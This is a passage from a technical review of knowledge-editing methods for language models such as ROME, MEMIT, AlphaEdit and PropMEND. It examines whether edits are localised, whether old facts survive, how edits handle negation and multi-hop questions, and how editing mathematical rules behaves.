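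A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A program could have the same limitation if it kept one table indexed by landmark and another by city.

Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying models, and it edits one fact at a time. Their later method, MEMIT, can compute one change for thousands of facts together, and it spreads that change over several neighbouring layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes AlphaEdit, by another group, as one of the methods that constrain the weight change to protect existing knowledge. AlphaEdit allows only changes that have almost no effect on a chosen set of keys. In the example with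 two directions, protecting (0.8, 0.6) this way would force the change onto (0, 1), as C did.

### Does the edit go where the model stores the fact?

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best in the middle layers, which is also where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this to confirm that the middle MLP layers store facts.

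But tracing results and editing success can agree on average even if tracing is useless for choosing where to edit a particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. For many facts, the traces peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing layer 6 should work better for facts that trace to layer 6.

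Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and that adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Edits had an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failures there, and there was little other variation for tracing to explain. Scores on rewordings varied more, but tracing added little there too. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of that variation, and adding the tracing results raised this to just 30.3%.

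Hase and colleagues then changed the task to suit tracing better. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer when noise was added to the subject, as in tracing. Tracing helped most with the last task, but explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The result was much the same for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. The same can happen in a program that looks up a city in a table and passes the result through ten functions before printing it. A programmer could insert `city = "Rome"` in any of the ten and make the program print the new answer, but the edit's success wouldn't show where the table is.

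Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, similarly concluded that a successful edit to activations is little evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. They developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations changed the model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

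Hase and colleagues think tracing is useful for a different question, about where a running model carries information, and they credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token. Localisation also has some support at a coarser level. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with those identified by tracing, though not exactly, so they chose their layers by direct testing.

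Other researchers still use tracing to choose layers. Wang and colleagues did so for editing rules, and *Moir* (2026) interprets a sharp peak in its traces as a sign of highly localised storage. But *Moir* also reports that the peak in one model, Qwen3, moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. The peak can also move when the prompt is reworded, which should not happen if the fact is stored at one address. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the Eiffel Tower's location traced to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third.

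Editing may not require finding a separate layer for each fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compares editing each fact at its own best layer, found by search, with editing all facts at one well-chosen layer. On CounterFact, the single layer scored at least 98.7% in all three models tested, compared with 100% for the best layer for each fact. On WikiBio, a harder dataset, the single layer scored 82.6% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 89.0% for the best layer for each fact and 68.9% for layers chosen by tracing.

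Tracing seems to identify a region where edits often work, but it is a poor guide to the right layer for a particular fact. This is adequate if the goal is only to change an answer, but less so if the goal is to replace the old fact, because the edit may leave the original in place.

### Is the old fact gone?

In the example with two directions, the key (1, 0) no longer returns the old value from the matrix. But a real model has many other layers, and ROME's only criterion for choosing a new value is whether the model gives the new answer, so it could choose a value that overrides the rest of the network.

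Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, used ROME and MEMIT to edit CounterFact facts in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They then trained a mask, a list of positions in the edited matrix whose weights should be set to zero. The training rewarded masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, set few weights to zero, and kept the model's behaviour close to the original. One mask had to work for 3,000 edits, so it could not contain a separate repair for each fact.

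They tested each mask on 1,700 edits it had not been trained on. Before masking, the old answer ranked above the new one in at most 7.2% of cases, and usually in fewer than 2%. With the mask, it ranked above the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and method. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. MEMIT changes several layers, but disabling part of one was enough.

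Setting weights to zero does not restore their earlier values. In the two-direction example, zeroing the lower-left entry of the edited matrix makes the key (1, 0) return (0, 0), which is neither the new value nor the old one. In the real models, the old answer did come back, so something must still have been able to supply it. This could have been other layers, as in the Hydra effect, or the remaining weights in the edited layer. The experiment does not show where the old fact survived.

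Holmov and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's signal for the answer about 35 times as strong as it was for the original fact. Attention in later layers then carried this signal to the output. The average probability of the answer rose from 4.5% for the original facts to 87% for the edited ones. An edit that made the new fact like any other would presumably not raise the model's confidence so much. The mask removed most of the extra attention and left the later MLP layers largely unaffected.

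When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while making new edits with ROME, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Their conclusion that the masked weights are necessary for editing is a little too strong, since some edits still worked, but most edits do seem to rely on the same small set of positions. We would not expect this of a method that simply wrote each fact into its own place. They did not test AlphaEdit.

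The old answer can also come back without any further change to the weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text is added. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but with Biden if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They also tried repeating the old answer and adding a short Wikipedia summary about it.

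With the Wikipedia text, an edited Llama model with 8 billion weights gave the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME, 53% after MEMIT and 73% after AlphaEdit, although all three methods had scored 100% on the edited prompts. Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already made a model return to its old answer after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or an older method, MEND, so these figures do not estimate how often edits fail in general. They show that a model can return to its old answer even after an edit with a perfect score, and that AlphaEdit's protection of other knowledge does not prevent this.

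Xie and colleagues traced the old answer's return mainly to attention in later layers. When they switched off the parts of attention most responsible in the ROME-edited Llama model, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The added text also weakened the new answer in the early layers, at the subject's last token, but the new answer still ranked above the old one there.

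They take this to mean that those parts of attention store the old knowledge. Alternatively, the model may have been partly copying, because the added text contained or described the old answer. Adding a passage about a third politician would help separate the two explanations. If the model then named that politician, copying would be the better explanation.

In an edited model, the old and new answers compete each time somebody asks the question, and a change in the prompt or in a few weights can determine which one the model gives. By contrast, if a program overwrites a 3 in a memory cell with a 5, every later read returns 5, whatever else the program has just read. Setting some of the cell's bits to zero may destroy the 5 but won't recover the 3. A backup elsewhere would survive, but the program would need an instruction to read it.

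### Editing when text is not written left to right

The models discussed so far read and write text from left to right. A single key per subject is plausible in such models, because the key at "Tower" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's location or its height.

Masked diffusion language models instead begin with a row of blanks and fill in some of them at each step until none are left. Each position can use information from both sides. Park and Jo applied MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, which have about 8 and 7 billion weights. Edits still worked best in the early to middle MLP layers at the subject's last token.

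Edits worked less well when the new answer was longer than one token. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", the method finds a value that makes the model predict both words while both are blank. But the model may fill in "Miami" first and then have to predict "Inter" with "Miami" already in place, a case the search did not cover. Edits to left-to-right models suffered much less, because during the search those models already predict each word of the answer from the ones before it, as they do when writing. Including half-filled answers in the search for LLaDA's new value restored much of the lost performance. Tests on CounterFact would hardly have revealed the problem, since about 98% of its target answers are a single token in LLaDA's vocabulary.

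The keys are also different in diffusion language models. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in LLaDA's first layer. The layer kept 84% of its effect on recalling the fact when those tokens could attend only to the words for the relation, such as "is located in", but 3% when each token could attend only to itself. The subject's key therefore already contains the wording of the question when the MLP layers look up the fact, so one fact has many keys. Editing only one of them may only partly change the model's answer to a reworded question.

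Guo and colleagues therefore made many versions of each new statement by hiding parts of the relation or adding text around it. They averaged the keys from all the versions and searched for one value that worked for all of them. To cover reverse questions, they did the same with the subject hidden and the new answer visible. This table gives the percentage of reverse questions that each model answered correctly:

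| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| Forward only, without hiding parts of the relation | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| Forward and reverse, one version each | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| Forward and reverse, many versions | 63.2 | 83.6 |

The forward edit had no real effect on reverse questions, even though these models can use information from both sides. The reverse fact still requires a separate edit, as with ROME.

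The share α of the edit that a question receives explains much of this. Guo and colleagues measured α in LLaDA at the position where each question activated the edit most strongly. For reverse questions, α was 0.08 with a forward edit, 0.56 once a reverse key was added, and 0.61 with all the versions. For questions about other subjects it was only about 0.03, so covering more wordings did not make the edit affect them much more.

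Edits that covered many wordings of a question still failed on others. Guo and colleagues also edited facts behind 2,272 questions that each model had initially answered wrongly, and had the edited models generate free-form answers. On reworded questions, LLaDA's answers were at least partly correct 25.5% of the time and Dream's 39.3%.

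## Do the consequences of a rewritten fact change with it?

Edited models usually give the new answer to the edited question, and often to rewordings of it. A program edit does more than this, since changing `geomean` also changed the check on its result and the negation of that check. Testing a fact edit in the same way requires a question about something that follows from the new fact but doesn't repeat it.

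### Negating the question

Negation is one of the simplest consequences of a changed fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English. After this edit, "English" is no longer a correct way to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", though many other completions are correct.

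They tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets and two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each dataset they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They also tried negated edits, such as "Darrieux's mother language is not English." The table shows the percentage of the time that Llama-3-8B gave the edited answer ("English" in the example) after MEMIT edits.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
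|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

If the edits worked like program edits, the model would rarely give the edited answer when the question conflicts with the edit. On Multi-CounterFact, it still gave the edited answer to 69.4% of negated questions. The rates for the other eight methods were similar, between 66.9% and 76.7%.

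Wiki-CounterFact is a partial exception. None of the nine methods made this model give the edited answer to more than 8.2% of the dataset's negated questions. But by a looser measure, the new answer was still more probable than the old one on 80.3% of those questions after MEMIT edits. The old answer should have been more probable, because the questions say "is not".

Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits probably rely on shortcuts and not on the meaning of the sentence. They compare the edits to adversarial attacks, in which a little meaningless noise makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. This conclusion requires that unedited models handle negation better than edited ones, but they do not report how unedited models did on the negated questions. One could test this by asking an unedited model to complete "The capital of France is not" and counting how often it answers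 "Paris". If the model gave the negated fact about 70% of the time on such prompts, edited facts would be behaving like the facts it already knew.

A model may already be inconsistent before it is edited. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trained a small model with 83 million weights and checked whether its probabilities obeyed the rule p(not A) = 1 − p(A). Their measure of how badly the model broke the rule was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards, so anyone who tested only the edited model would have wrongly blamed the edit. Llama-3-8B is about a hundred times larger and probably handles negation better, but that needs measuring.

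The results for negated edits depend less on this missing baseline. The dataset's new answers are false, so an unedited model would presumably not often name English as Darrieux's mother language. Teaching the model that her mother language is not English shouldn't change that, yet after such edits the model gave the answer the edit had denied to 81.5% of plain questions. On Wiki-CounterFact, the figure was still 43.6%.

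The models' structure also gives reason to expect trouble with negation, although this is an inference that Liu and colleagues did not test. MEMIT and similar methods make their change at the subject's last token, which a left-to-right model processes without access to the words that follow. The edited layer therefore adds the same thing at "Darrieux" whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not", and only later computation can take the "not" into account.

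This can't be the whole explanation. If a model also looks up ordinary facts at the subject's last token, the same problem arises with them, yet on Wiki-CounterFact the later computation evidently did respond to "not". The strength of the edit may also matter. Holmov and colleagues found that a ROME edit can send a much stronger signal than the original fact did, and later layers that can handle "not" with an ordinary fact may be unable to overcome it.

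### Asking whether the new fact is true

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether complete statements, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", were true or false. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of the edited prompts but scored 37.3% on the true-or-false test. The corresponding figures for Llama-3-8B were 98.2% and 64.6%.

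These pairs of numbers are not quite comparable. Liu and colleagues gave the unedited models the true-or-false test, but used the answers only to decide which statements to count. They left out statements for which the unedited model gave neither answer, and statements that the model labelled true both before and after the edit. Leaving out the second group avoids crediting the edit for answers the model already gave, but it also removes correct answers and lowers the score. Liu and colleagues report no scores for the unedited models, so it is unclear how reliably these models label a statement true when they have learned the fact.

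Another weakness is that "true" is the correct answer to every statement, so a model that always answered "true" would get full marks. This might explain why Qwen2.5-7B, after edits on the MQuAKE dataset with a method called EMMET, called 74.1% of the new statements true but gave the new answer to only 38.2% of prompts. Including statements with the old answer, which the edited model should call false, would show whether it was agreeing with everything.

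In the small model that Hase and colleagues trained, editing made this kind of inconsistency worse. Their measure of the mismatch between a claim and the statement that the claim is true rose from 0.40 to 0.52. So faults the models had before editing probably don't explain all of the true-or-false results, though it is unknown how much the edits contribute in larger models.

### Questions that need another fact

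Two benchmarks from 2023, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, set the pattern for testing what else an edit changes. MQuAKE uses multi-hop questions, such as who is married to the president of the United States after an edit has changed the president. *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which reviews this work, reports that edited models generally do worse as the number of steps increases from two to four. RippleEdits, introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, sorts its questions by how they relate to the edit. Only five of the ten earlier benchmarks that *UniEdit* (2025) compares include multi-hop questions.

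*SUIT* (2025) gives RippleEdits scores for 100 single edits. After AlphaEdit edits, the model correctly answered every question that used another name for the edited subject. It answered 48.2% of questions that start from the edited fact and then need another, like the one about the profession of Prince's new sibling. But it answered none of the questions that reach the edited fact through another subject, like the one about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. MEMIT and the paper's own method also scored zero on these. Three scores of exactly zero may mean that the sample contains few such questions or unusually hard ones, so they are better evidence that these questions are difficult after an edit than that they are impossible.

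RippleEdits also covers facts that follow from the edit by a logical rule. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns that Donald Trump is president but still names Jill Biden as first lady. On this kind of question, AlphaEdit scored 21.0% and MEMIT 18.8% in *SUIT*'s test. *ChainEdit* reports a similar score for MEMIT, 18.6% with Llama-3-8B. The two papers differ much more on other names for the same subject, where MEMIT scored 13.1% in *SUIT*'s test and 75.7% in *ChainEdit*'s.

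*COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) made the questions harder by asking about sets. One question is where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. The dataset lists Los Angeles for *Christine*, and Los Angeles and San Francisco for *Pacific Heights*, so the answer is Los Angeles. If an edit adds San Francisco and New York to the list for *Christine*, the answer should become Los Angeles and San Francisco. After single edits with MEMIT, Llama-3.1-8B gave 4.9% of the answers that the edit should have added and 33.2% of those that should have stayed.

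Some other models scored higher, but not always for good reasons. Cheng and colleagues looked at individual answers from a smaller Qwen model and found that it tended to repeat the edited content in response to any related question. In the example, a model that repeated the new list for *Christine* would get credit for naming San Francisco, even though it would also wrongly name New York. This is much like giving "English" after "is not", because in both cases the edit makes certain words more likely whenever the subject comes up, whether or not they fit the question.

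Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, report a performance gap of up to 24% between edited facts and facts that follow from them. Their evidence is weak because the versions of GPT-2 they used did badly even on the edited facts. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered under 4% of direct questions exactly right on one dataset and none on the other.

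If an edit to one fact leaves a related fact unchanged, the model may still be behaving as a program would. A program could store the president and the first lady as separate constants, so changing one would not change the other. A language model that has read "First Lady Jill Biden" thousands of times may well store that fact separately too. Asking for the spouse of the president is a fairer test because the question specifies both steps, and a program that looked up the president and then the spouse would give the new answer. Even then, a model may have a shortcut that skips the intermediate step, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had from Dallas to Austin.

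A model can also fairly be expected to give the new answer only if it has learned the other fact and can combine the two. *PropMEND* controls for this by using invented people and well-known countries. In a typical text, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model must then give the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. The unedited model, which has 1.5 billion weights, correctly answered 91.2% of simple questions like "What is the currency of the United States?". With the text about Jacobson in its prompt, it correctly answered 63.1% of the two-step questions. After MEMIT had put the same facts into the weights, it answered 16.0%, compared with 8.0% for a model that had not been given them. So the model could often combine a new fact with one it had already learned, but it rarely did so when the new fact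 came from an edit.

### Editing the consequences too

One remedy is to work out the consequences and edit them as well. Dong and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They search Wikidata, a large public database of facts, for relations that regularly go together. For example, a person's mother is usually the spouse of that person's father. This search produced 3,120 candidate rules.
2. They ask the language model which rules hold generally and keep those.
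3. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, they ask the model who Carol's spouse is. If the model answers "Mary", they add the fact that Alice's mother is Mary.
4. They edit the original fact and all the new ones together.

With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this raised the score on facts that follow by a logical rule from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate for the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, which Dong and colleagues attribute to a flaw in how MEMIT handles several edits about the same subject. With a version of MEMIT that fixes this flaw, the success rate fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%, and the score on facts that follow by a logical rule reached 61.5%.

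The method had little effect on multi-hop questions, however, where the MEMIT score rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. This is as one would expect, because the method adds consequences that a set of rules predicted and doesn't make the model use the new fact in other computations. Similarly, a programmer who updates separate constants for the president and the first lady gets two correct answers, but neither constant depends on the other.

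*PropMEND* tries to change how the edit itself works. Further training on a new sentence computes a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each weight to make the sentence more probable. *PropMEND* passes this gradient through a second network before applying it. To train the second network, Liu, Durrett and Choi made thousands of practice edits, tested the edited model on questions that follow from each new fact, and adjusted the second network to improve the answers. An older method, MEND, trains its second network on rewordings of the new fact instead. When one version of *PropMEND* was trained on rewordings, its score on two-step questions fell from 56.7% to 10.6%.

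Some test questions involved entities, such as countries, or relations, such as a country's currency, that did not appear in the second network's training data. The table gives the percentage of two-step questions that the model answered correctly.

| Method | All familiar | New things | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
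| *PropMEND* | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| *PropMEND*, larger and with more training | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| New fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

On familiar material, *PropMEND* did as well as putting the fact in the prompt, and the larger version was almost perfect. But when both the things and the relations were new, a network about 20 times as large with over seven times as many training examples improved the score by only 0.1 points. The second network therefore seems to have learned mostly how to prepare for the kinds of questions it was trained on. In a program, a routine written years after an edit to `geomean` can call it and get the new result, even though nobody prepared the edit for that routine.

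On RippleEdits, a model edited with *PropMEND* correctly answered 22.4% of the questions whose answers do not appear in the edit, compared with 9.2% for the unedited model and 12.7% for MEMIT. Putting the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. The scores are low partly because many of these questions concern obscure people whom a model with 1 billion weights may have no information about.

### Why the consequences stay behind

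One proposed explanation is that the model identifies the edited subject only after the layer that was edited. To answer the question about Paisley Park Records, a model may first identify the founder, Prince, and then look up his sibling. Suppose an edit changed the sibling in layer 6, using the key at the token "Prince". The question does not contain that token, and the model may not identify Prince until layer 15. The vectors have passed layer 6 by then, so the key never reaches the edit. If the model can still find the old sibling in a later layer, it will give the old answer. That layer then holds a second copy of the old fact, like the version number that the Java compiler had put into another file.

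This would explain why *SUIT* found no success when the edited fact came last in the chain but partial success when it came first. An edit to the first fact can act early, leaving later layers to retrieve the second. *PropMEND* provides some indirect support. Its questions start from the edited fact, and in a 28-layer model, editing layers 18 to 22 gave 56.7% on familiar material, compared with 41.2% for only the five layers above them. Late edits may leave too few layers for the remaining step. Neither result shows which layers retrieve each fact, so patching activations during multi-hop questions would be a better test.

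The other proposed explanation is about gradients. Dong and colleagues mention work by Qin and others that relates ripple effects to GradSim, a measure of how similar the gradients of two facts are. The reasoning behind it is simple. If a small training step makes fact A more probable, its effect on fact B is approximately

$$\Delta \log p(B) \approx \eta\, \nabla \log p(A) \cdot \nabla \log p(B)$$

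where η is the size of the step and each ∇ is a gradient, a list with one number per weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning A also teaches B. If they are at right angles, B stays where it was.

The same is true of the earlier network with two weights, where the gradients of the answers to questions A and B are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so an editor could change A's answer without changing B's. That was useful because the questions were unrelated, but if B's answer should have followed from A's, the edit would have left the two inconsistent. An editing method that keeps facts apart to avoid damage may therefore make it harder for related facts to change together.

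Gradient similarity helps predict which facts will change with an edit, but it doesn't explain why a model stores two related facts in such different ways. The order of the layers might be part of the reason, since the same fact can have quite different gradients when the model uses it at different layers.

### Changes that should not happen

Edits can also change answers that have nothing to do with them. The usual locality tests check a fixed list of unrelated questions, so they can miss changes nobody thought to look for. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare longer texts from a model before and after an edit. One language model reads samples from both versions and describes how they differ. A second model then uses the description to try to tell which version wrote each new text.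 They accept the description only if the second model does better than chance.

Researchers used ROME to edit ten unrelated facts in Llama3-8B, such as the year a missile entered service and the name of Jane Seymour's father. By the usual measures, the edits worked. Accuracy on the edited questions rose from 35.8% to 98.3%, and scores on a standard personality test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" barely changed.

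The longer texts did change. The edited model often drifted from the prompt to the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. When it continued sentences about entertainers, it regularly turned the entertainers into political figures. It also endorsed dominance more often and was readier to justify harm or deception. For one set of prompts made from the openings of Wikipedia sentences, about 37 of 50 descriptions passed the blind test. The differences were moderate. When the successful descriptions were used to rank two texts, one from each version, the ranking was correct about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

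None of the ten edits was about Albanian politics, but one changed the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Pope and colleagues suggest that this edit spilled over into other topics. That is plausible but untested, since they examined only one set of edits. Repeating the experiment with Lima in place of Tirana would help test this. If the edited model then started writing about Peru, the substituted city would be the likely cause.

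A program edit can also surprise the programmer, as when `geomean` failed for −4 and −9, but the programmer can trace such effects through the code that uses the edited line. The only connection between Seyler's last home and the careers of entertainers is that the same weights help produce the model's answers about both.

### Which consequences should a changed fact have?

Hase and colleagues argue that, unlike in the cases so far, it is often hard to say what else should change when a fact is rewritten. In their example, a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, but this doesn't determine whether they are both American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. It would be similarly unclear where the British prime minister lived if no longer at 10 Downing Street, or what the Apollo astronauts brought back if the moon were made of cheese.

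Philosophers call this the problem of belief revision, and they have no agreed solution. A common principle is to give up the beliefs that explain the least, but people can disagree about which those are. The right conclusion also depends on one's other beliefs, and researchers rarely check what else an edited model believes. Hase and colleagues add that a model may represent the beliefs of many different writers. If so, it is unclear whose belief an edit changes.

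Some of the benchmarks have the same problem, as with the question about Prince's mother. Dong and colleagues use a rule that siblings have the same father, but an edit that makes Alice and Carol siblings doesn't say which father they now share. Their system can represent both possibilities, but somebody still has to choose between them. In an example from Moteu Ngoli and colleagues, changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian should also change her husband's nationality, because spouses usually share one. But a model that left the husband British would hardly be wrong.

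Hase and colleagues invented a world in which they know how strongly facts depend on each other, and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about it to train a language model. In this world, for example, people's education affects their likely occupation, so an ideal reasoner that has read the same sentences can calculate how probable each occupation becomes after an edit to someone's education. For facts whose most probable answer should have changed, the model gave the right answer 97% of the time before the edit and 1% of the time after it. But the training sentences also stated people's occupations directly, so the model could have memorised education and occupation separately, and a program that stored them in two separate lists would have failed in the same way.

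Several of the tests remain valid despite the objection. Whatever else one believes, a person whose mother language is English does not have a mother language that is not English, so the tests with negation and with true or false statements remain valid if someone supplies the missing baselines. Questions that use another name for the same subject also remain valid, as does finding the places that two lists have in common. A multi-hop question remains valid if the edit gives no reason to doubt the other fact the question depends on.

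The questions about Adam Jacobson meet this condition especially well. Jacobson is invented, so the model has no earlier information about him to revise, and his birthplace has no bearing on which currency the United States uses. Disagreement about what ought to follow therefore can't explain MEMIT's score of 16.0% on those questions.

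## What happens when the edit changes a general rule?

The consequences of changing a mathematical rule are less open to dispute than those of changing a fact. If the geometric mean of a and b is redefined as √(a+b), the answer for 20 and 16 becomes 6, regardless of one's other beliefs. A rule edit is also a stricter test, because the model has to calculate answers it wasn't given, whereas after a fact edit it can answer many questions by repeating the new answer.

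### One rule in three forms

Wang and colleagues, whose change to the geometric mean has served here as the example of a program edit, made 200 such changes to rules of mathematics and physics. They started from RuleEdit, a 2026 benchmark by Jizhi Zhang and colleagues with 80 rules about geometry, and named their extension RuleEdit-200. Every rule comes in three forms. After the edit, the forms for the geometric mean are:

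- a formula, G = √(a+b)
- a description, "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers"
- a numerical instance, which works out the result for 16 and 9 as √(16+9) = 5

The evaluation includes two scores in addition to reliability, generalisation and locality. Instance portability measures whether the model applies the new rule correctly to numbers. Rule understanding measures whether it follows the new rule consistently across the three forms. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, grades the models' free-form answers.

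A test of instance portability shows little if it has the same answer as the edit. In Wang and colleagues' example, the edit uses 16 and 9 and the test uses 12 and 13. Both pairs add up to 25, so the right answer is 5 each time, and a model could pass by repeating it. The edited model, GPT-J, wrote that √(12+13) = √25 = 5. It probably did the sum, because √25 does not appear in the text of the edit, but 20 and 16 would have been a better choice because the answer would be 6.

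### Editing one form at a time

Wang and colleagues tested existing methods by editing each form separately and averaging the scores. On Qwen2-7B, MEMIT succeeded on 97.83% of the edited prompts but scored 39.92% on instance portability and 19.63% on rule understanding. Stating the rule in the prompt gave 50.58% on instance portability and 29.13% on rule understanding.

GRACE, another method, stores a replacement activation for each edited prompt and uses it when a new input looks similar enough to that prompt. It scored 95.16% on edited prompts but 3.17% on instance portability. An edit with GRACE is much like changing one entry in the table of 10,000 answers.

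A person who saw any one of the forms could work out the other two, since even the numerical instance includes the calculation. MEMIT seems mostly to have changed how the model completes one kind of sentence, without changing a rule that the other kinds depend on. Going from a formula to a number may work much better than going from a number to a formula, but Wang and colleagues report only averages that combine the two directions.

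For the geometric mean, we can rule out that the edit never reaches the other question, as may happen with the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The prompts for the formula and the description both begin with "The geometric mean", so an edit to the formula at the word "mean" adds exactly the same thing to both, as with "is" and "is not". But MEMIT chooses that addition to make the model print the new formula, without also requiring the right description.

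Some of the inconsistency may also predate the edit. Before editing, GPT-J gave the formula for the geometric mean as a × b for one wording of the question, but correctly described it as the square root of the product for another. When asked for the geometric mean of 12 and 13, it answered 156, which is the product without the root. Wang and colleagues do not report scores for unedited models, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 97.83% and 19.63% comes from editing.

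The edits also changed outputs that should have stayed the same. MEMIT's locality score on Qwen2-7B was 46.25%. When Wang and colleagues asked an edited GPT-J for the formula for the arithmetic mean, it started writing about the geometric mean, though it still gave the area of a circle correctly.

### Do different layers hold different forms?

Wang and colleagues suspected that the three forms depend on different parts of the network. They used causal tracing on four models, adding the noise to the name of the rule. For every form, the largest effects were at the last word of the name. The layers differed:

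| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Numerical instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 3–5 | 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7–9 | 15–16 |

The 1,000 prompts traced for each form were 200 prompts repeated five times, so the repeats add no new rules. Still, the pattern is similar in all four models.

They take it to mean that the model stores the forms in different places, and suggest that middle layers do more of the computation. Their example prompts make this hard to accept. The description prompt is "The geometric mean can be described as", and the instance prompt is "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is". The vectors at "mean" can't depend on later words, so they are identical in both prompts. The model therefore can't be calculating with 3, 9 and 27 at that point.

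The two prompts can differ in how the later words use that position. These words may draw on it in early layers in the description prompt and in higher layers in the instance prompt. That would produce the two peaks even if the model had a single representation of the rule. So the tracing results are good evidence that the model uses the rule's name at different depths for different questions, but weak evidence that it stores the rule more than once.

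### Three patches to one rule

Based on the tracing, Wang and colleagues developed Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE), a version of MEMIT that receives all three forms. In the early layers, it looks for a matrix Ŵ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum \lVert \hat W k_f - v_f \rVert^2 + \sum \lVert \hat W k_d - v_d \rVert^2$$

The keys and values are k_f and v_f for formulas, and k_d and v_d for descriptions. A separate change to the middle layers does the same for instances. On Qwen2-7B, DMLE reached 64.58% on instance portability and 87.63% on rule understanding.

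This looks like strong support for choosing layers by form, but DMLE differs from the MEMIT baseline in two ways, because it also gets all the forms at once. Wang and colleagues separated the two in an ablation, here meaning a comparison of versions of the method:

| Edit | Qwen2-7B, instance portability | Qwen2-7B, rule understanding | LLaMA-3-8B, instance portability | LLaMA-3-8B, rule understanding |
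|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.92 | 19.63 | 26.58 | 12.38 |
| All forms, same layers | 50.58 | 82.50 | 35.50 | 42.25 |
| All forms, layers chosen by form | 63.92 | 84.88 | 40.42 | 44.25 |
| DMLE | 64.58 | 87.63 | 41.21 | 45.88 |

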